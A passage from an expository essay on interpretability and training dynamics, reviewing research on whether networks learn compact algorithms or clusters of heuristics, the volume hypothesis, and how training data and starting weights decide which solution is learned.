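Errors also cancel among neurons that share a frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network of 512 neurons that adds on a 23-hour clock. Each neuron's output contains a useful signal and two error terms that depend on the neuron's phase (the point where its wave starts). The phases at each frequency are evenly spaced around the circle, so the error terms cancel when the neurons' outputs are added.

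One error remains because all the neurons share a factor that depends on the difference between the two inputs. In an idealised version of the network, this factor produces false peaks at twice each input. For 3 + 5, the right answer, 8, gets a score of 10.5, while 6 and 10 get 4.75 each and all other answers get −1. The network still answers correctly, but adding more neurons of the same kind would not remove the false peaks.

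He and colleagues also explain how each neuron ends up with a single frequency. With small starting weights, a neuron begins as a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest and takes over. The neurons hardly affect one another at this stage, which fits Hänni's suggestion that training draws many circuits more or less at random.

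### One procedure or several clues

This can reasonably be called one algorithm used five times, because each frequency follows the same formula with a different k and gives evidence about every sum. A shallow heuristic, by contrast, would be useful on only some sums.

But the frequencies also combine to narrow down the answer. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, though neither remainder is enough to show this by itself. This is an example of the Chinese remainder theorem, and McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks carry out an approximate version of it. The neurons at each frequency pick out a set of candidate answers, and the sum favours the candidate that is in every set. The range rules and last-digit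 rules for 47 + 38 combine in a similar way, although no single formula generates them.

The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the size of the clock. McCracken and colleagues proved that six randomly chosen frequencies are enough, on a 113-hour clock, for a 95 per cent chance that the right answer leads by at least a tenth of its own score. On a clock ten times as large, eight are enough. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the clock's size. A cluster that needed new pieces for every new range of sums would grow much faster.

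The task does not determine how many frequencies a network uses. Networks can solve it with one, though they rarely do. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs use every possible frequency, which would be 56 on a 113-hour clock. Adding another layer or a learned representation reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

McCracken and colleagues also discuss a dispute about the rearrangement task. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained in the same way and found circuits that sort rearrangements into classes called cosets. The even and odd rearrangements are the simplest example. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for all groups. They tested only modular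 addition and relied on Stander's results for rearrangements, so the broader claim needs more evidence.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do modular addition on a 59-hour clock. They concluded that some networks used the method Nanda and colleagues had described, while others used a different one. They named the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza.

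The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying numbers that come from the two inputs. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle and finds which "slice" it falls in. This requires only absolute values, which are easier for an ordinary layer to compute. The Pizza's score for an answer is the Clock's score multiplied by

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)|.

This factor is close to zero when the inputs are almost opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums.

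Other frequencies can compensate because they put the same inputs in different places. One Pizza network used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For inputs that are 26 apart, the factor is only 0.03 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. The network got 32.8 per cent of answers right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4 per cent with three. They also found extra circles where pairs that had been almost opposite lay close together. This looks like the gap-covering that Hänni expected, but the extra circles had little effect on the network's final answers.

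*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined 703 trained networks and found nearly the same arrangement of inputs in the first layer of both kinds of network. A network that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a Clock also had the midpoint pattern of the Pizza. The 2025 paper concludes that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

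This is strong evidence that the networks' first layers are alike, but weaker evidence that their whole procedures are. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, the Clock network still got every answer right with three circles, while the Pizza network made errors that depended on the distance between the inputs. The two networks could therefore share an early step and differ later. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also include in the family a third pattern, which keeps the two inputs separate, because flattening it produces the midpoint pattern. Including more patterns makes the claim that all members of the family use one algorithm less informative.

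An exact formula for what a layer computes may not explain how the layer computes it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed one step of the Pizza algorithm by trying every possible input, but did not work out how the layer performs that step.

### The same algorithm in more neurons

If a network can hold several copies of one algorithm, the number of neurons the algorithm occupies may be a poor measure of its size. *Grokking Can Be Steered* tested this with arithmetic on a 31-hour clock, using a network with 256 neurons in its first hidden layer. Standard training produced a circuit that effectively used 154 neurons, or 60 per cent. This effective count reflects how evenly the output weights are distributed among neurons. Rescaling every neuron's gradient to the same size produced a circuit that effectively used 254 neurons, or 99 per cent.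 Both networks used the same trigonometric algorithm, and test accuracy was 99.8 per cent with standard training and 97.6 per cent with rescaled gradients.

The difference was larger in wider networks. With 2,048 neurons, the standard network effectively used 332 of them, while the other effectively used 2,046. A difference remained after unneeded neurons were deleted. One deletion method could reduce the standard networks to between 33 and 98 neurons while keeping test accuracy at 95 per cent, but the others still needed between 138 and 229.

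Neuron counts are thus a poor measure of an algorithm's size in bits, though they can matter in other ways. The spread-out circuit withstood random deletions better. The concentrated circuit learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,540 for the spread-out circuit and 1,410 for a new network. The concentrated circuit's almost unused neurons accounted for about two thirds of its advantage over the spread-out one.

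### The "bag of heuristics" position

A stronger position is that a network contains only heuristics. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, an essay on interpreting neural networks, defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data. Examples include a lookup, an if-then rule and an arithmetic operation. Every layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs.

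The essay uses "all there is" to mean that this is a useful model of what networks compute, and that networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that never occurred in training. It uses "all you need" to mean that learning enough heuristics and ways to combine them would lead to artificial general intelligence and beyond, a claim it makes with less confidence.

This definition covers much more than shallow heuristics. Adding two digits and a carry is a simple, local function, so even the carry procedure would count as a bag of heuristics.

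Critics object that search and planning need more than heuristics. A chess program searches by trying a move, working out the new position, continuing from there and comparing the results with those of other moves. A rule such as "take an undefended piece" does none of this. The essay argues that heuristics could carry out each step of a search, so a network made of heuristics might still plan. It leaves open whether one well-known chess network looks ahead or has only learned patterns that span several moves.

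No behaviour could count against this reply because, as the essay concedes, an unlimited bag of heuristics can reproduce anything. The essay suggests that the more testable claim is that people will be able to understand the pieces. But understanding the pieces would not settle the question. Logic gates are easy to understand, yet a list of a computer's gates doesn't make it obvious whether the computer is searching for an answer or looking it up in a table. The essay also warns that researchers find simple heuristics more easily than complex structures, so the evidence probably overstates how common the heuristics are.

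### When to call it one algorithm

There is no agreed test for whether a set of circuits amounts to one algorithm. It is more useful to ask what the circuits share, what happens when one is missing, and whether they fail together.

A set of circuits is a better candidate for a single algorithm if the circuits share a rule. In modular addition, once the formula is known, specifying another frequency takes less than six bits, because there are only 56 to choose from. The shared formula shortens the description more than it shrinks the network, because most neurons serve only one frequency and much of the circuit is repeated for each. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B have no known formula in common, so they look more like a collection of separate heuristics.

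Removing a circuit also helps to distinguish these possibilities. Without its carry step, the school method of addition fails on every sum that needs a carry. A cluster of heuristics that loses one should fail mainly on the inputs that heuristic covered. A network that loses one of several copies of an algorithm should become slightly less confident on every input. Experimenters should remove a whole functional part, such as a frequency, because the effect of deleting individual neurons depends heavily on how the network was trained.

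By this test, the Pizza network is a mixed case. With one circle left, it still got about a third of the answers right, and the distance between the inputs determined which ones. Each circle therefore works well on its own set of inputs and poorly on others, as a heuristic does, even though all the circles follow the same formula.

When parts of a network fail together, that is evidence that they use the same procedure. The false peaks in He and colleagues' analysis come from a factor common to all the neurons, so summing doesn't remove them. The Pizza algorithm's weak spots differ between frequencies, so circles at other frequencies can make up for them. On unfamiliar inputs, several copies of one procedure could fail together, whereas in a cluster of heuristics, a rule for the size of the answer might fail while a rule for its last digit still worked.

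## Does training pick solutions in proportion to their volume?

The argument from volume predicts what a network learns only if gradient descent finds solutions in rough proportion to their volume. Researchers test this by comparing trained networks with networks that have randomly drawn weights and fit the same data. Under the volume hypothesis, most weight settings that fit the data also give good answers on new examples, so the random networks should generalise about as well as the trained ones.

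### A million trained networks

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues ran an early test in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 images from the MNIST collection. They did this a million times from different random weights, stopped each run once the network got every training image right, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. They counted each of the about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sets of answers as a separate function. They also estimated how often each function would come up if they instead drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data.

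The two sets of frequencies were very close. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability in both, and their two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Trained networks got 1.88 per cent of the test images wrong on average, compared with 1.61 per cent for random ones. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for several variants of gradient descent and for other data, including pictures of clothing and film reviews. They concluded that volume largely determines what training finds, and that the optimiser and its settings matter less.

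However, they could not sample random networks that fit 10,000 images, because almost none do, so they used a formula that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. They mention that Wenzel and colleagues, who sampled networks of finite width, found larger differences. The match between functions is also less detailed than it sounds, because each test image had its own, nearly independent chance of being misclassified. The probability of a whole set of answers was therefore roughly a product of 100 separate probabilities, and the agreement may mean little more than that trained and random networks tend to misclassify the same images.

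### Guess & Check with 16 images

With very few training images, researchers can draw random networks until one fits. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this and also tried other methods that use no gradients. With so little data, they reached test accuracy comparable to that of gradient descent and concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

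Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this result to the starting weights. Their networks learned from 16 images to tell zeros from sevens. When they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, random networks that fitted the 16 images scored 82.8 per cent on test images and trained networks scored 83.6 per cent. With standard starting weights, which are smaller, trained networks scored 96.3 per cent.

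Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once a network classifies all 16 images correctly. The gradient then almost disappears, and training stops while some images are still close to the boundary between the two classes. Random networks don't have this problem, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number in this kind of network changes the size of the outputs but not the classification.

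The trained networks were still more accurate than those found by Guess & Check when Peleg and Hein stopped training early and compared networks with similar losses, after adjusting for the scale of the weights. This control matters because Guess & Check stops as soon as every training image is classified correctly, while gradient descent goes on lowering the loss. They also ran gradient descent from the random fits, which already classified every training image correctly, and it improved almost all of them on test images. In this setting, then, gradient descent tends to find networks that make up only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

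Sampling random networks until one fits the training images is practical only for very small training sets. If a random network's answers were coin tosses, one network in 65,536 would fit 16 images and one in 4.3 billion would fit 32. Peleg and Hein therefore used only two classes and at most 32 images.

### Measuring volume with a guided random walk

Physicists have a similar problem when they count how many arrangements of a material's atoms have a given energy. The counts vary enormously from one energy to another, and random draws almost never find arrangements with rare energies. Wang–Landau sampling, introduced in 2001, estimates these counts with a guided random walk. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) applied it to networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. A network with N such weights has exactly 2<sup>N</sup> settings, so measuring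 volume means counting settings.

The program keeps a table with a cell for each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy. Each cell holds an estimate of how many weight settings have that combination, and all the estimates start out equal. At every step, the program does the following:

1. It flips a few randomly chosen weights and works out the new training and test accuracy.
2. If the new cell has a lower estimate than the current one, it accepts the change. If the new cell's estimate is 1,000 times higher, it accepts the change only one time in 1,000.
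3. It multiplies the estimate of the cell it ends up in by a factor, which is about 2.7 at first.

The program visits common combinations more often at first, so their estimates rise and it becomes less likely to return to them. Once it visits all the cells about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The program then replaces the factor with its square root and starts another round with finer corrections. Pakman and colleagues stopped when the factor was below 1.00001. The program uses the test images only to sort the settings into cells, so the random fits are not trained on them.

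Earlier experiments with related methods had supported the volume hypothesis. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, found that most of the volume with very low training loss had high test accuracy in a small network that classified points on a spiral. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used techniques from molecular simulation to handle continuous weights. On four tasks, the networks that took up the most volume at low training loss did at least as well as those trained with SGD, although this advantage faded at a width of 1,000.

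### Training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict with Peleg and Hein, so they used training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images with ten classes. Their base network had 75,958 weights. A deeper version had one more layer, and a wider version had 128 hidden neurons instead of 64. The longest run took 645 hours.

They compared the most common test accuracy among random fits with the average accuracy after gradient descent. Gradient descent cannot make small changes to a weight that has only two values, so they used a method that adjusts a continuous number behind each weight and uses its sign as the weight. With 30 MNIST images, the base network scored 28.5 per cent with random sampling and 58.7 per cent with gradient descent. With 600 images, the scores were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent. The table shows gradient descent's lead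 in percentage points, including on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

| Images and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

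Each of these runs used the whole training set at every step. Pakman and colleagues also trained with small batches, which makes 12 comparisons in all. The lead shrank in all 12 between 30 and 300 images, but grew in four between 300 and 600. The largest increase, for the deeper network on MNIST, may be noise, because accuracy varied by four to six points between training runs.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that volume matters more as data accumulate. Whether their figures show this depends partly on the measure. A lead in accuracy, measured in percentage points, tends to shrink as both methods approach 100 per cent, but the ratio of their errors can grow. On MNIST, the base network's random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as its trained versions with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rose for all three networks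 on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

The test accuracies of random fits also clustered more tightly as the training set grew. If their spread shrinks as fast as the trained networks' lead, a trained network remains just as unusual among random fits. Pakman and colleagues didn't measure how unusual the trained networks were, because their sampling covered a range of only about ten points of test accuracy around the most common value. In 15 of the 18 cases in the table, the trained networks' average falls outside any such range.

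The amount of data probably isn't the whole explanation either. Yang and colleagues used only 250 training images in their MNIST experiment, fewer than the 300 at which Pakman and colleagues still found leads of 8 to 17 points. But Yang and colleagues' network had 362 weights, or about 1.4 per image, whereas the base network had about 250 per image. The journal version of their paper (2026) reports that high-volume solutions have a larger advantage in narrower networks. Volume may therefore be a better guide to which solutions training finds in small networks than in heavily overparameterised ones.

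### Width and depth

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that the answer can depend on a network's shape. Their networks have to reconstruct a hidden table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. In their experiments, the table was five-by-five and had rank one, meaning that each entry was the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Those ten numbers determine all 25 entries, so 15 measurements can be enough for a learner that favours rank one, but not for one that treats every entry as independent.

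The network's guess is a product of several weight matrices, in some versions with a simple non-linear step between them. In a very wide network, each entry of the guess is the sum of many small random contributions, and the entries behave like independent random numbers. Fitting the measurements then reveals nothing about the rest of the table. Alexander and colleagues proved that as width grows, Guess & Check becomes no better than drawing one network at random and ignoring the data. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had earlier proved that gradient descent from very small starting weights recovers the table in a two-layer version. So in at least one proven case, gradient descent generalises but choosing solutions by volume alone does not.

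Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so it is close to rank one before the network is fitted to any data. Alexander and colleagues proved that the chance of a random fit generalising badly falls in proportion to one over the depth. Random fits generalise well here because the hidden table also has rank one, and the proof doesn't cover tables of higher rank.

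These theorems make strong assumptions. The one about width excludes ReLU, the most common non-linear step, and fixes in advance how closely a network must fit the measurements. A stricter requirement might let Guess & Check succeed at any given width. The width theorem does not contradict the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues, whose guarantee needs more examples as the network gets wider.

Experiments on width and depth do not agree either. The table shows how each change affected the accuracy of random fits.

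| Source | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang | Not reported | Better |
| Peleg and Hein | Little change | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | Worse, down to chance | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Slightly better in five of six cases | Mixed |

The tasks, the amount of data and the kinds of weights all differed, so it is unclear which difference matters. Peleg and Hein's trained networks improved with width while their random fits did not, which suggests that in their setting the benefit of extra width came from gradient descent.

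### The volume around one trained network

Wang–Landau sampling is too slow for large networks. Scherlis and Belrose instead measure only the region around one trained network, such as Pythia 31M. They move the weights in a random direction until the outputs change by more than a small tolerance, and repeat this for many directions. The region extends much further in a few directions than in the rest, and those few account for nearly all the volume, so a plain average of the samples is almost always far too low. To reduce this error, they sample more often from directions in which the gradients were small during training.

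They used this method to compare two image classifiers. Both had low loss on the training data, but one was trained with an extra term that encouraged wrong answers on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" classifier generalised worse, and by the end of training the region around it had a smaller volume than the other's. Its region had been the larger one until about step 30,000, when the two classifiers' losses on new images also began to differ sharply.

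The volume hypothesis predicts this result, but the result does not show that training selects by volume, because Scherlis and Belrose produced the bad solution by changing the loss. They also say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They measure only one region around one network, which leaves out the other places in weight space where the same solution occurs. A solution with many interchangeable versions could have a small volume around each one and a large total volume.

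Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training samples individual weight settings in proportion to volume. Gradient descent approaches the bottom of a valley much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, so it doesn't spread evenly over the valley. They find it more plausible that training reaches each low-loss region in proportion to the region's volume, however it samples within that region. If an algorithm and a cluster lie in separate regions, this weaker claim would be enough for the regions' volumes to determine how likely training is to find each one.

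### Volumes of known mechanisms

These experiments measure test accuracy or outputs on a particular set of examples, so none of them shows whether a solution is one algorithm or many heuristics. Under Mingard and colleagues' method, a carry procedure and 500 separate rules would be the same function if both gave the same answers on the test questions.

Experiments on grokking bear more directly on this question because they compare memorising solutions with generalising ones. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares gradient descent to cooling a material so quickly that it gets stuck in a poor arrangement. It reports that generalising solutions had an even larger advantage in volume than in earlier work, but gradient descent still became trapped in solutions that did not generalise. An optimiser based on Wang–Landau sampling removed the delay before generalisation without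 constraining the weights. This suggests that, at least early in training, the solutions with the most volume were not the ones gradient descent found most easily.

Two networks can be equally accurate on test data and still differ inside. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks sampled by volume with networks trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, after both kinds had learned modular arithmetic. After both then memorised some noisy examples, the sampled networks still scored about 95 per cent on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75 per cent. The sampled networks' weight matrices also used more independent directions. These measurements don't show which algorithm either kind of network used.

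The missing experiment would use a task with a known compact algorithm and a known set of heuristics, both correct on every training example. Wang–Landau sampling could group the weight settings that fit the data by mechanism instead of by test accuracy, which would give the total volume of all the settings that implement each mechanism. The experimenters would then train the same network thousands of times from random starts and count how often each mechanism appeared.

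Suppose the algorithm has 1,000 times the volume of the cluster. If training followed volume, about 999 runs in 1,000 would produce the algorithm. If only ten runs in 1,000 did, the odds of getting the algorithm would be 1 to 99 instead of 1,000 to 1, so findability would have favoured the cluster by a factor of about 99,000. Repeating the experiment with larger algorithms, and with more or larger heuristics, would show how this factor depends on A, b and k.

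The hardest part would be recognising which mechanism each network uses. Testing on inputs outside the training range would expose a cluster of heuristics that fails on them, but a larger cluster could pass, so the experimenters would also have to examine the network's internal workings. They would have to do this automatically at every step of the random walk, and Pakman and colleagues needed up to 969 million steps for each of several parallel walks. Many networks would probably contain parts of both solutions and need their own category.

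Counting how many training runs reach each outcome also fails if one outcome is too rare to appear. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour after training, which is almost exactly the probability that training produces it. Comparing that volume with the volume of the finished solutions would directly measure how findable those solutions are.

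## How training data and starting weights decide the outcome

Several experiments come close to the test just described. The experimenters worked out which solution each trained network had learned, then changed the training data or the starting weights to see whether the solution changed.

### Graphs beyond a network's reach

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained transformers to tell which pairs of nodes in a graph have a path between them. The training graphs had 20 nodes, and each possible link had an 8 per cent chance of existing. Two-layer transformers made almost no mistakes on new graphs of this kind. But when a graph consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes, they almost never got the whole graph right. They also failed on graphs made of two separate groups of ten nodes, with every node linked to all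 the others in its group.

The general algorithm for this task is repeated multiplication. It starts with a grid that has a 1 wherever two nodes share a link, and also along the diagonal. One attention layer can multiply three copies of this grid, which gives a non-zero entry for every pair of nodes at most three links apart. A second layer multiplies three copies of that result, which reaches nine links, and a third layer reaches 27. For a simplified transformer, Ye and colleagues prove that L layers can handle any graph in which no connected pair is more than 3<sup>L</sup> links apart. They also prove that this limit, which they call the network's capacity, is exact if no weight is negative.

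Trained two-layer networks were over 99 per cent accurate on pairs of nodes up to 9 links apart, and three-layer networks on pairs up to 27 links apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. The ends of a ten-node chain are nine links apart, so the two-layer networks that failed on chains had enough capacity to solve them.

The models had instead partly learned a heuristic that counts each node's links and predicts a path if both nodes have many. In a random graph, this heuristic is often right because well-connected nodes tend to belong to the same large piece. In the two separate groups of ten, every node has nine links, so the heuristic predicts paths between the groups that don't exist.

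In the simplified network, the weights split mathematically into a part that carries out the algorithm and a part that carries out the heuristic. Training on graphs in several pieces weakens the heuristic, because it wrongly treats the pieces as connected. Training on connected pairs beyond the network's capacity strengthens it, because the algorithm cannot reach them and the heuristic often gets them right. In a one-layer network, both parts grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 steps, then the balance of the data determined which one dominated.

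When Ye and colleagues removed every training graph beyond the one-layer network's capacity of three links, the algorithm's share of the network's squared weights rose to nearly 100 per cent. Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on restricted graphs also succeeded on the two chains. But the restriction can go too far. When the one-layer network's training graphs had no paths longer than two links, it handled short test chains but not longer ones. With a few graphs beyond capacity in the training data, the networks still solved the chains perfectly as long as the algorithm's share stayed above roughly 90 per cent.

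Training on harder graphs pushed the network away from the general algorithm and toward the heuristic. The algorithm was the same size in bits in both cases, but on the harder graphs it could no longer reach zero training loss alone, which left errors for the heuristic to reduce. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of graphs caused the difference, although leaving out graphs with long paths also changes other statistics, such as the typical number of links.

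### Few tasks or many

A language model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, an ability called in-context learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied a simple version in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight coefficients. The prompt gave up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and their sum weighted by those coefficients, plus some noise. The network had to predict the sum for new inputs.

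A network can do this in two ways. It can store all the coefficient lists from training, check how well each one fits the examples, and answer with an average that favours the best matches. Or it can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the coefficients from the examples and works for any list. The stored lists resemble a cluster with one piece per task, so they take up more room as tasks are added, while ridge regression does not.

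With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved as if they had stored the tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression, the general method. The effect of further training reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, training on more examples of each task made a network rely more on stored tasks. Above it, more examples brought the network closer to ridge regression. Surprisingly, networks above the threshold settled on ridge regression even though it fitted the training data slightly worse than stored tasks, which always give the lower training loss.

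The threshold rose in proportion to the number of coefficients, from about 2<sup>14</sup> tasks for eight coefficients to 2<sup>16</sup> for 32, while the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, as expected if storing many tasks requires larger weights.

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used a task with more than two solutions. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from between 4 and 2,048 different ten-state Markov chains, which are random processes where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A network can identify which stored chain produced a sequence, or it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. Either method can use the frequency of each state or of each pair of neighbouring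 states. A weighted mixture of the four resulting algorithms reproduced the trained networks' predictions almost exactly.

With 128 chains, the general method based on pairs appeared after about 600 steps. Later the network went back to using stored chains, and it got worse on new chains but not on the training chains. This is the reverse of grokking, where memorising comes first. The two findings are compatible because in grokking both solutions answer every training example correctly, whereas here the stored chains predict the training sequences better than the general method does.

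### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed a formula for which solution dominates at each point in training. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the memorised solution is

γN<sup>1−α</sup>ΔL − ΔK,

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorised solution's loss is, and ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each solution needs, then raised the result to a power. That power, α and γ are the only numbers they fitted to the networks' behaviour.

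At first N is small, so the penalty outweighs the difference in loss and the model favors the simpler general method. As training continues, the difference in loss counts for more and can outweigh the penalty. The switch happens when the two terms are equal. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the penalty would make the switch happen four times later, and so would halving the difference in loss. Adding tasks increases the penalty, because there is more to store, and reduces the difference in loss, because the two solutions' predictions become more alike. The formula therefore predicts that the time before the switch grows faster than the number of tasks, and the experimental results largely matched this prediction.

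The formula closely matched transformers' behaviour on three kinds of task, including Raventós and colleagues' regression. But Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about long training. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, networks drifted slowly towards the memorised solution even when there were many tasks. Raventós and colleagues had trained a smaller network for two million steps, four times their usual length, and found that its threshold did not move, but they could have missed a sufficiently slow drift.

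A good fit to the network's behaviour also doesn't show that training trades off loss against complexity. The formula assumes both solutions are available from the start and leaves out how the network learns them.

### A race between circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied networks trained on Markov chains by cutting one internal connection at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. They found a separate circuit for each of the four algorithms. The table shows when each algorithm dominated.

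| What the network does | When |
| --- | --- |
| Predicts from how often each state has occurred | Early in every run |
| Uses those frequencies to identify a stored chain | Next, with fewer than about 94 chains |
| Uses pairs of states to identify a stored chain | Later, with fewer than about 94 chains, or after long training with up to about 7,000 |
| Predicts from what followed the current state earlier in the sequence | With more than about 94 chains, permanently if there are more than about 7,000 |

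The last algorithm uses a circuit called an induction head. Its first layer records which state came before each position. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads which states followed them. The memorising circuit instead averages information about all the pairs into a short list of numbers that identifies the chain, and later layers use this list to retrieve the chain's probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the list from one sequence while the network was processing another, the network predicted as if the second sequence came from the first sequence's chain.

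The threshold at 94 chains seems to result from a race between memorising the chains and forming the induction head. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time to form regardless. Once one circuit predicts better, the network relies on it more, which leaves less gradient to train the other. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains and differing only in their random seeds, some formed the induction head fairly early, and the rest had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

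Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast the network learned each circuit. Slowing the learning of the induction head, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which chain it was seeing, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold. The first test is cleaner evidence for findability because it left the size of both circuits unchanged, whereas telling the network the chain's identity also reduces what the memorising circuit has to do.

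The upper threshold appears to be a limit on storage. Between the two thresholds, the general method dominates at first, but the memorised one eventually replaces it. The wait grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the upper threshold, so halving the distance roughly quadruples the wait. This could explain the disagreement about long training, since a network would drift towards memorising below the upper threshold but not above it. But the figure of 7,000 comes from extrapolating a curve, and nobody has located both thresholds in the regression task.

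In all these experiments, the memorised solution has a lower training loss than the general one. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) is closer to the question of which perfect fit a network learns, because it studies a shortcut based only on position that reaches 100 per cent training accuracy. The paper proves that, under its training procedure, a transformer avoids this shortcut if the training data are diverse enough. This condition is harder to meet when more tokens can trigger the rule.

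### When more data slow generalisation

More examples are not always better, even when they all follow the same rule. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) trained small transformers to fill in a scoring table that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. The inputs were two strings of five letters, and every entry inside the 6-by-6 table follows from three neighbouring entries and a comparison of two letters. The study used between 200 and 100,000 training examples and counted the steps a network needed to get a given share of new tables entirely right.

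Networks reached high accuracy fastest with an intermediate number of training examples, and the largest sets slowed them down. In three-digit multiplication, more data sped up generalisation until the benefit levelled off, but large datasets slowed learning when the networks had to write out intermediate steps.

To find out why tasks differ, So and colleagues used rows of 20 cells, each 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The networks had to predict the next eight rows. The table compares three such rules. Its middle columns show how many bits of information the most informative one or two of the three old values give about a cell's new value, when all starting rows are equally likely.

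| Rule | From at most one value | From at most two | Effect of more data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 0.094 bits | 0.75 bits | Faster, then no change |
| 90 | 0 | 1 | Less delay after fitting the training data, but slower overall |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | Networks rarely generalised |

Rule 90 is the parity of the two neighbours, and Rule 150 is the parity of all three cells. As with the staircase targets, a rule is easier to learn when part of its input already has some predictive value. In principle, no single cell predicts the output of Rule 90, but in a small dataset one can do so slightly by chance. The share of ones is typically about two percentage points away from half among 500 random bits, and about 0.2 points away among 50,000. More data therefore weakens the accidental patterns that help the network start learning.

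So and colleagues tested this by choosing training rows with 13 to 15 ones to create such patterns. On larger datasets, the networks then learned Rule 90 in far fewer steps, even though they were tested on ordinary random rows. In another experiment with 2,000 examples, removing the single-cell patterns from the first update made the networks slower to fit the training data on average, although this also changed other features of the rows.

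This evidence concerns only the cellular rules. So and colleagues did not measure similar patterns in the DNA task, where another cause may be the growing effort of memorising whatever the network's partial rule does not yet explain. Their averages also leave out runs that never reached the required accuracy within 50,000 steps. Still, the Rule 90 experiments show that a larger dataset can make it harder both to memorise the data and to find the rule.

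### Two ways to sort a list

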